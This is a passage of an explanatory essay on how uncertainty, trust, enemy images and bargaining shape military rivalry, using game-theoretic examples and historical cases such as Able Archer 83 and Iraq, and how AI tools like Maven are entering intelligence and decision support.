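# Uncertainty, Trust and Information Between Military Rivals in the Age of AI

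## Why states cannot be sure of each other, and where AI enters

Governments that see each other as possible enemies must decide how many weapons to buy, how ready to keep their forces and, in a crisis, whether to fight. They make these decisions without knowing for certain what the other side can do or intends to do. Scholars of international relations have long treated this uncertainty as a cause of arms races and wars, including some that neither side wanted. Armed forces and intelligence services now use artificial intelligence to watch and interpret their rivals, but a rival's own AI is also another source of uncertainty. Whether AI will lead to fewer wars or more is disputed.

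### Capabilities and intentions

A state's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its intentions are what it means to do with them. Outsiders can count some capabilities. Satellites photograph submarines in port and missile silos, though a crew's training or the quality of software is much harder to see. Intentions cannot be photographed because they exist in the minds and private papers of a few leaders, who can change them.

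Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, set out the pessimistic view in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He treats intentions as a kind of private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Every government knows that its rivals may have good reason to mislead it, either to look peaceful while planning an attack or, if they are peaceful, to look fierce enough to deter one.

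Rosato considers the usual indirect clues to a state's intentions and rejects them. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and a state that wants only security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. Buying defensive weapons proves little, because governments have failed to agree on which weapons are defensive, as they found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Past conduct is a guide only while the same leader faces the same circumstances. Even a correct reading of a state's current intentions can become outdated when its leader or the balance of power changes.

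Rosato concluded from this that intense competition between the United States and China was virtually inevitable if China's rise continued. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) took up the argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, published in *International Security*. Rosato's argument needs more support at one step, because even if governments can never be certain of each other, restraint might make sense with a good deal less than certainty.

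Officials do form views of a rival's intentions, but different officials rely on different evidence. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Intelligence agencies focused mostly on the rival's arsenal and inferred its intentions from that. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders in person. Yarhi-Milo did not ask which group was right. The difference matters here because intelligence agencies are also the ones adopting AI fastest, to help them count weapons.

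### The security dilemma

Inside a country, someone who doubts a business partner's promise can sign a contract and go to court if the partner breaks it. Governments have no equivalent. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, with exceptions, but no one can compel a great power to obey it. Scholars call this absence of any authority above states "anarchy", though it does not necessarily lead to disorder.

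*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how anarchy affects states that would rather live in peace. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose a government builds missile defenses around its cities. Its neighbor, which relied on missiles to deter an attack, buys more because fewer would now get through. The first government sees the new missiles but cannot establish that they were bought for defense.

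Washington and Beijing were already in a similar position when Rosato wrote. The Obama administration kept asking China to clarify its intentions while shifting military and diplomatic effort toward Asia, and Chinese leaders voiced serious misgivings about American plans. In 2012 the US ambassador to China, quoted by Yarhi-Milo, said that governments around the world saw "a question mark" over China's intentions.

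### Trust as a probability

Enough doubt about a rival's intentions can make even a peaceful state arm. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation." Mistrust is the belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation. Beliefs come in degrees, so trust can be written as a probability, *t*, that one state assigns to the other preferring mutual restraint to exploiting it.

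In this example, two states must each choose whether to show restraint or arm, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show how much a peaceful state values each outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best. Restraining alone is worst, because it leaves the state exposed. Assume that a trustworthy rival will restrain and an untrustworthy one will arm. Restraint is then worth 4*t* on average, and arming is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). Restraint pays only if

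4*t* ≥ 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*),

which works out to *t* ≥ 2/3. A peaceful state that is 60% confident in its rival expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. If the rival is just as peaceful and just as unsure, it arms too, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Nobody in this story is greedy or has misread the evidence. They were simply not confident enough.

The example assumes that a peaceful rival always shows restraint, but one with doubts of its own might arm anyway. If it showed restraint only nine times in ten, the trust needed would rise from 67% to about 74%.

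The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a peaceful state likes mutual restraint best. A 2006 review of Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* points out that analysts more often begin from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. If the 3 in the table were a 5, the state would face that dilemma and would arm even if it were sure its rival would not. Better information about the rival would then not change its choice, although it can in the game with a 3.

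Changes in the payoffs can also lead a state to restrain itself, even if its trust in its rival stays the same. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does less harm, when exploiting others brings smaller gains, and when mutual cooperation brings larger gains or its breakdown does more harm. In the table, a one-point change in any of these four directions lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half, so the state that was 60% confident now restrains itself. Jervis added that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, which makes misplaced trust easier to survive.

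The payoffs are invented, and no government calculates *t* so precisely. Still, the arithmetic answers part of Rosato's case by showing that restraint can be reasonable without certainty, and that a modest shift in one side's beliefs, in either direction, can change the decision.

### From raw data to a leader's decision

Those beliefs come in large part from intelligence. *AI and expertise* is an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin. It describes intelligence work as leaders delegating observation and interpretation to a service that can look where they cannot. Suppose a rival drives missile launchers out of their garrison one night. Several things have to happen before a president or prime minister hears about it, and by 2026 AI had a part in each.

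The first step is collection, which requires pointing a satellite or an aircraft at the right place. The US Air Force has experimented with software that uses live data to predict where sensors should look next, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* (2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had added more than 200 satellites in two years. Defense officials concede that they gather data faster than they can turn it into usable intelligence, which is much of the reason for automating the later steps.

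The next step is fusion, which means matching the photograph of the launchers with other intelligence, such as intercepted radio traffic and reports from agents. The best-known American tool for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, Washington Institute, 2026) describes how US forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on February 28, 2026. AI-enabled systems centered on Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, added another layer of reasoning. By September, the Pentagon's AI chief was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

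Interpretation means judging what the fused picture shows, such as whether launchers are on exercise or getting ready to fire. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, software scans each picture before a person does. Rear Admiral Michael Baker said in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* (2026) that the computer helps choose which images deserve attention, and the analyst works out "what it means." The analyst's notes then go back into the AI systems to improve later analysis.

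American and Israeli intelligence combined hacked surveillance feeds with communications data and a long record of behavior to predict where Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would be on the day they killed him, according to Business Standard's *The hyperwar is here* (2026). Predicting one man's movements from his habits is a different problem from predicting whether a government will attack. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) notes that contractors have reportedly tested tools for the second task as well. Such tools have little data to learn from, because wars between states are rare.

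In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI had produced an intelligence report without human involvement, apparently the first of its kind, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* (2026), they are meant to draft assessments and check findings, while people keep making the important decisions.

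The last stage is recommendation. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven weighing the available weapons against an observed threat and presenting a commander with options. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends actions while people keep the formal decision. A mistake at any stage can affect that decision. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US forces came close to boarding a Chinese vessel earlier in 2026 because of a flawed report prepared with AI.

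Most of the documented recommendations concern targets in a war already under way. Erskine and Miller write that AI now influences decisions to start wars indirectly, through the intelligence that leaders receive, though they consider a more direct role imminent. Skill at recommending targets is little evidence of skill at advising on whether to go to war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. A president also cannot learn from a list of targets what the other government will do once it has lost them.

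### The Pentagon's push for speed

American policy is to move faster. On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War issued an AI strategy ordering the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy set up seven fast-moving projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support and battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." A third aims to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure," a phrase the strategy leaves largely unexplained.

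The armed forces are to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not written into law, and the secretary listed testing and certification among the areas where barriers must be removed. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its users intend.

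From Washington's perspective, this is a way to stay ahead of rivals who are doing the same. Russia and China are adopting their own decision-support systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* (2026), and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. A Chinese planner reading the memo would learn that American forces intend to decide and strike faster, using software that has been tested for less time, but not how well any of this works.

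### AI as a source and AI as an unknown

The planner's problem is separate from the one that Maven addresses. AI can help a government learn about a rival's forces, but the government may not know how capable the rival's own AI systems are, where in the decision-making chain they are used, or what they would do in a crisis. A country could have superb satellite analysis and still know little about its rival's software.

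The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tested the effect of this second kind of uncertainty in 2023 and published the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. It had 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security play out a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, each able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack (a second-strike capability). CSIS split the players at random into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other was told those capabilities were unknown.

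In the opening round, the two groups chose much the same mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, with no statistically significant difference between them. With so few players, only a large effect would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that not knowing about a rival's AI is harmless. The discussions are more informative. Players who did not know what AI they faced put more effort into diplomacy. They also wanted to send extra surveillance to find out whether the rival was using AI that might misread them. Some worried that this attempt to learn about the rival would create a security dilemma by undoing their efforts to calm things down.

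CSIS also argued that algorithms should strengthen deterrence if they reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing, a possibility that much of the writing on AI and war has neglected.

### Four positions

Views on how AI will affect military rivals fall into four broad positions. The first is that officials read new evidence through an enemy image, a settled belief that the rival is hostile, so better information from AI will mostly confirm what they already think. The second is that wars begin when rivals misjudge each other's strength or resolve while bargaining, and that AI can prevent some of these wars by correcting the misjudgment. Others counter that accurate information can itself provoke war, for instance by showing a government that it could win now or that its rival will soon be too strong to fight. The fourth position is that AI will add confusion by giving each side new capabilities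 the other cannot gauge and new ways to deceive or be deceived.

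## How uncertainty becomes distrust and an enemy image

The view that officials will fit whatever information AI supplies into an existing enemy image is based on older research into how suspicion grows. The argument starts with how two states can come to distrust each other even when neither means the other harm.

### The spiral

Jervis (1976) gave the standard account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. States in a security dilemma assume the worst, so each reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds in kind. Each response then looks to the other side like proof that it was right to worry. Scholars call this sequence a spiral.

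Suppose a trading country builds more warships to protect its merchant fleet. Its neighbor becomes a little less sure that the trading country is peaceful and builds ships of its own. The trading country knows it never planned an attack, so it finds it hard to believe that the neighbor acted out of fear, and looks for a worse explanation. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote in 1951 that people feel their own fear of the other side vividly but "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear."

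Some officials have managed to see their own country as a rival might. When a 1907 British Foreign Office memorandum presented Germany as a threat that Britain had to contain, Sanderson, a retired head of the office, objected. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the empire must look like a giant sprawled over the globe "with gouty fingers and toes stretching in every direction." Few of his compatriots could believe that anyone saw them that way. George Kennan, the US ambassador in Moscow, tried something similar in *Foreign Service Dispatch 116, of September 8, 1952* (1952). He told Washington that Soviet leaders had come out of the Second World War with no wish for another major war for a long time, and then considered how NATO had affected their thinking.

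Historians disagree about whether the First World War began with a spiral of distrust. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later blamed the arms race and the suspicion it caused. Some historians, notably the German Fritz Fischer, put more weight on Germany's aggressive aims.

### One build-up, two readings

How far should trust fall when a rival arms? That depends on how often the observer thinks a peaceful state would do the same thing. Suppose the observer starts out 60% confident that the rival is peaceful, and assumes that a hostile state always arms. Let *a* be the probability that a peaceful state arms because it is frightened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

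trust after the build-up = 0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4).

| What the observer believes | *a* | Trust before | After one build-up | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful states often arm out of fear | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Peaceful states have nothing to fear from us | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

(The last column treats the second build-up as a fresh piece of evidence.)

Both observers saw the same ships and did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether their own country looks dangerous from outside. That disagreement can decide policy. If both had started 80% confident, the observer who allows for fear would fall only to 76%, still above the two-thirds that made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example, while the other would fall to 44% and arm.

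Jervis gave a reason to expect the harsher reading to be common. Governments that are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that those intentions are obvious to others. They also tend to take credit when a rival behaves well and to blame the rival's character when it behaves badly. Evidence about what the rival fears might help, but a sharper photograph of the ships would not, since nobody disputes that the ships exist.

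### Distrust without a mistake

Trust can also fall when nobody is biased. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) analyzed an arms race between states unsure of each other's aims and found that escalation gives a rational observer reason for fear. Aggressive states are more likely to arm, so arming is evidence of aggression, though often weak evidence. The same model suggests that weak states, and states that would suffer especially from arms races and war, will hold back in order to look peaceful.

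*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd, 2005) argued that serious distrust between states is usually deserved. Two states that both want only security can still spiral into conflict, which Kydd called tragic. But such spirals should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves, because peaceful states have a good chance of recognizing each other as peaceful. In Kydd's interpretation of the start of the Cold War, an initially trusting United States learned to suspect a Soviet Union that may well have been expansionist.

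Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, dispute Kydd's claim that tragic spirals must be rare. Kydd based the claim on an analysis of a single encounter, but rivals deal with each other for decades, and one side may misread the other's moves without the other finding out.

The payoffs in the earlier table illustrate their argument. Two peaceful states, each 60% confident that the other is peaceful, take turns moving first, and the one that moves second sees the first move before responding. One act of restraint in twenty looks like arming. The state that moves first will show restraint, because that has the higher expected payoff. If it arms, its rival will arm too, and it gets 2. If it shows restraint, it gets 4 when the rival is peaceful and reads the move correctly, and 0 otherwise, which averages about 2.3.

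Now suppose the one-in-twenty mistake happens in the first round, and the rival misreads the first state's restraint as arming. Because peaceful states so rarely look as if they are arming, the rival's trust drops from 60% to 7%, and it arms on its turn. The first state never learns that its move was misread, so it sees the rival arming for no apparent reason. Even after allowing for the chance of a mistake on either side, its trust falls to 13%, and it arms too. Neither state then trusts the other enough to try restraint again, so both keep arming indefinitely.

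Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if both states had known about the misreading, the first would have understood its rival's reaction and kept showing restraint until the rival recognized it. Two peaceful states would then have eventually reached peace.

Better sensors solve only part of this problem. If one act of restraint in a hundred looked like arming, mistakes would be less common, but each would do more damage, cutting trust to below 2%. In a version of the model where each generation remembers only the other side's latest move, rivals fall in and out of conflict, and the share of time they spend in it never shrinks to zero, however rare mistakes become. These results depend on the assumption that states care only about the current round, whereas real governments sometimes risk restraint now for a better relationship later. Still, the model draws attention to how a rival interpreted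 one's own last move, which satellites cannot photograph.

### The image of the enemy

So far the observers have revised their beliefs whenever they saw something new. An observer who already holds an enemy image is a harder case. The classic study, *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962), examined John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti analyzed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and scored separately how hostile Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong and successful the country seemed to him, and how good or bad he judged it to be overall.

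When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. He took friendliness as a sign of trouble, and his overall judgment of the country hardly changed. If an observer believes that a hostile state under pressure will behave just as a peaceful one would, then peaceful behavior is not evidence of peaceful intent, and under Bayes' rule the observer's trust stays the same.

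*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* found the same habit in Dulles's public arguments, including his response to the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin died in 1953. Dulles could reinterpret almost any objection as support. His public statements may not match his private beliefs, since a secretary of state also has to keep allies and voters in line. Eisenhower and Dulles did change their view of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, according to Ullrich in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*. Rivals can miss agreements during such a delay. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, asked whether the two sides missed chances to limit the arms race, meaning cases in which both would have preferred an available deal to none.

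Jervis warned against treating all this as a failure of reasoning, because evidence about intentions nearly always fits several explanations and nobody can interpret it without some prior theory. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move into an existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be the better one. Even so, Jervis thought officials more often err by clinging to a theory than by dropping it too soon. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people took longer to recognize playing cards whose colors were reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. In 1940 the British expected German ships to break out into the Atlantic. When they spotted German ships heading toward Norway, the sighting seemed to confirm this mistaken prediction, because ships bound for the Atlantic would at first have taken the same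 course.

Rivals often hold similar enemy images of each other. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, traveled around the Soviet Union in 1960 talking to ordinary people. They saw America much as Americans saw the Soviet Union, as a country with an aggressive government that deceived its own people and could not be trusted. Bronfenbrenner called this a mirror image.

Projection, or attributing one's own motives to someone else, is a different error, and it can make a rival look better or worse than it is. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper thought that Chamberlain wanted peace and assumed Hitler must want it too. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned of this kind of mistake and blamed unrealistic expectations of the Soviet Union for what it called the "detente illusion" of the 1970s. But a state that would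 use a military exercise to hide an invasion may suspect its rival of doing the same.

In 1995, the political scientist Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller traced the image one country forms of another to three judgments: whether the other country presents a threat or an opportunity, how its power compares, and how its culture compares. A threatening country of similar power and culture is seen as an enemy. A much weaker one that offers something to gain may look like a colony whose people need guidance. The enemy image also includes details nobody has observed, such as a small, calculating leadership working to a plan. Jervis had noted that governments overestimate how coordinated their rivals are, partly because they see the finished policy and not the arguments behind it.

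The enemy image affects which evidence gets attention. Yarhi-Milo called this selective attention in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), which extended the archival research described earlier. She found that leaders drawn to vivid impressions sometimes ignore costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. They often set aside their own experts' evaluations too, according to Debenedetti's *Q&A* (2016). An intelligence agency might therefore produce a better estimate and still fail to change the president's mind.

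In its strongest form, the argument is that even intelligent leaders who pay attention to the facts can hold on to an enemy image. They see a rival's arming as confirmation that it is dangerous and its restraint as a sign that it is weak or plotting, and their officials look hardest for whatever would matter if the image were true. More information of the same kind only makes them more confident. Two intelligence failures show how this can happen inside a government.

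### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide effort to detect the preparations. They called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Moscow sent its stations abroad lists of signs of a coming attack. Officers in London were to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British, later said that many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow, by his account, then took the reports as grounds for more alarm.

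Lights on in a defense ministry are weak evidence of a coming attack unless someone knows how often they are on in quiet times. The stations were not asked as urgently for signs that no attack was coming, and an officer who reported that nothing was happening risked looking lazy.

The KGB also had a computer model. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 report, declassified in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. Its designers chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 above all, and the score partly reflected that memory.

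In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet planners had reason to take the exercise seriously, since they had used maneuvers to prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. How close this came to causing a war is still disputed, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without realizing it.

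An American intelligence estimate in 1984 had concluded instead that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using Warsaw Pact archives. He found that Soviet intelligence knew the exercise was only an exercise, and that RYAN was still being built in 1983. That evidence makes it seem doubtful that war was close, but it doesn't explain the raised alerts. The distortion in the reporting is better documented than its effect on the Kremlin's decisions.

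### Iraq: concealment as proof

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion the following year, inspectors found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, many of them secretly, and had kept poor records.

Saddam Hussein had deceived UN inspectors for years, so analysts had reason to be suspicious. But they treated even inspections that found nothing as evidence that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. In 2005, the presidential commission on the intelligence failure concluded that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

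In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray described an intercepted conversation in which Iraqi commanders discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. American officials took it as evidence of a cover-up. According to captured records and interviews with Iraqi officials, the regime was by then trying to remove traces of its old weapons programs so that it would pass inspection. The same order might have come from a government that was hiding weapons or from one that was afraid of being accused.

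The commission also found that analysts had seen tanker trucks, which they associated with chemical weapons, more often in satellite images of suspect sites and took this as a sign of growing activity. But US satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often, so some or all of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures.

*Ehninger's Argument Violin* (2006) notes that official inquiries attributed the failure over Iraq to faulty data that led to bad policy, and it also criticizes the public argument before the war. Jervis, who later studied the case for the CIA, did not think better analysis would have shown that Iraq was disarmed. The available evidence did point toward weapons, but it should have left analysts much less certain than they were. The case does not show that an enemy image decides everything. Still, less certainty might have mattered to a government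 choosing whether to invade.

### Would AI harden the image?

In The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, Nishank Motwani, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that if a government already thinks a rival is malign, AI is likely to reinforce its belief that the rival's forces are there to attack. In Motwani's example, an American AI system analyzes Chinese exercises in the South China Sea, concludes that they are a prelude to an attack on Taiwan, and recommends sending aircraft carriers. Officials agree because the system has processed more data than any person could. Beijing cannot tell whether the carriers are a response to its exercises or how far a machine influenced the decision. Each side becomes more suspicious of the other.

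The scenario is plausible, but it assumes that the system gets the exercises wrong and that officials accept its answer, which are the two points that most need proof. There is some reason to worry about the second, since Small Wars Journal (2026) cites substantial evidence that making an AI system more transparent can raise people's trust in it without improving their decisions.

Motwani's main evidence comes from policing, where biased data have led police to target minorities disproportionately. Software trained on arrest records may send officers back to neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, where they make more arrests and generate more records. This shows that a system can inherit a bias and reinforce it, but not that it makes its users' beliefs harder to change. Police forces also make many similar decisions, which lets outsiders detect a skewed pattern, while warnings of war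 are rare and mostly concern events that never happen.

One part of the analogy does carry over. With the tanker trucks in Iraq, suspicion determined where the cameras pointed, and the images then increased the suspicion, without any AI. Software that points satellites toward suspicious places could repeat this mistake faster, especially if analysts' conclusions go back into the system as training data. People could also build the software to count how often it photographs each site and correct for the differences.

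A 1961 study described by Jervis comes closer to Motwani's worry. Psychologists showed ambiguous pictures to police students, and advanced students saw more violence in them than beginners did, apparently because training had made violence more familiar. A model trained mainly on a rival's past attacks might develop a similar tendency. But the pictures had no correct interpretation, so the study could not show whether training had made the students more or less accurate.

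Motwani also wrote that no technical fix can override the insecurities behind these perceptions, but Reagan's case shows that enemy images can change. In late 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that Washington should tell them nobody intended one. He recalled in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States. He met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 and several times after that. In 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory, and in May 1988 Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan that month whether the Soviet Union was still an evil empire, he said no and explained that the phrase had belonged to "another time, another era."

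Gorbachev's actions and Reagan's impressions of him did more to change this image than a growing supply of intelligence. The intelligence agencies were watching a Soviet arsenal that was still very large, and they took longer to revise their view of Soviet intentions. Jervis had suggested in 1968 that people keep an established image more easily when contradictory evidence arrives in small pieces, which they can explain away one at a time, than when it arrives all at once. Gorbachev's concessions came close together and were hard to explain away. An AI system that updates its assessment of a rival every few minutes would deliver most of its evidence in small pieces, unless its designers made it collect the contradictions and present them together.

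## The case that better information prevents war

War is expensive, so even governments that think the worst of each other have a reason to avoid it. If both sides lose by fighting, many wars probably begin because one side misjudges what the other can do or will tolerate, and AI might correct that mistake in time to prevent war. Most scholars accept the first part of this argument, about how wars begin. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) describes a near-consensus that war can result when each side knows things the other does not.

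### Why there is a deal to be had

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments heading for war do not avoid the losses by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the fighting would decide. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would.

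More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs each side *c*, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *c*. The more a war would cost, the more room there is for a deal.

The result holds only if the states can divide what they are fighting over and their leaders do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thought both conditions usually hold. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Some disputes are harder to split, such as the quarrel over who should be king of Spain that preceded the 1870 war between France and Prussia. Fearon blamed politics and custom for the difficulty, since the candidates could in principle have taken turns as king.

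This challenges the spiral as an explanation of war. Mutual fear can explain why two states arm, but if they go to war when neither wants to, something must also have stopped them from negotiating a peaceful settlement.

### Why states miss the deal

One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is disagreement about who would win a war. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.6, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory, A will insist on at least 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.5. No split satisfies both when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined cost of war. Here they add up to 1.4, and the limit is 1.2.

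Fearon did not think ignorance alone could explain this. Sensible leaders would realize that the two estimates cannot both be right. If they pooled what they knew, they would find a deal, but they don't because each also wants good terms. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, while a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. When B can say anything without consequence, it will say whatever will make A demand the least, so A learns nothing by asking.

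The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits this account well. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's army chief of staff put his country's odds of winning at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had offered compromises throughout 1903, but Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. Fearon pointed out that they could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

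If Russian intelligence had been able to judge the Japanese army for itself, Russia would not have had to rely on what Japan said. AI could get around a rival's incentive to bluff by inferring the rival's strength from evidence the rival does not fully control.

### A weak rival or a strong one

A hypothetical example shows how much such a tool might help. War again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, but this time A does not know whether B is weak or strong.

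| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **A's chance of winning a war** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **What A can expect from war** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **The most B will concede** | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. If A demands 0.5, both kinds of B accept. If A demands 0.9, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3. Let *q* be the probability, in A's mind, that B is weak. The high demand is better for A when

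0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which works out to *q* > 1/3. At *q* = 0.5, A can expect 0.6 from the high demand and 0.5 from the low one, so it makes the high demand and war follows half the time. A knows the risk and takes it anyway. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI agents that bargain with each other: a bigger demand pays more if the other side accepts it, but the other side is more likely to refuse.

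A now gets a tool that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. When the tool reports that B is weak, A's belief that B is weak rises to 0.8, and A makes the high demand. When it reports that B is strong, that belief falls to 0.2, and A makes the low demand. War now happens only when B is strong and the tool misidentifies it as weak, which is half of 20%, or 10%. Each war destroys 0.2 of the territory's value, so the tool reduces the expected loss by 0.08. In this case, the two sides share that gain equally.

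A less accurate tool might not reduce the risk of war. If it were right only 60% of the time, a report that B was strong would still leave A 40% confident that B was weak. That is above one-third, so A would ignore the report, and the risk of war would stay at 50%. The tool changes A's behavior only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

The example also assumes that A starts out willing to gamble; a more cautious A can react to the same tool very differently. And it leaves out how B might respond to being watched. A weak B gets 0.5 if A thinks B is strong and 0.1 if A knows the truth, so B has good reason to try to fool the tool.

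### What AI could add

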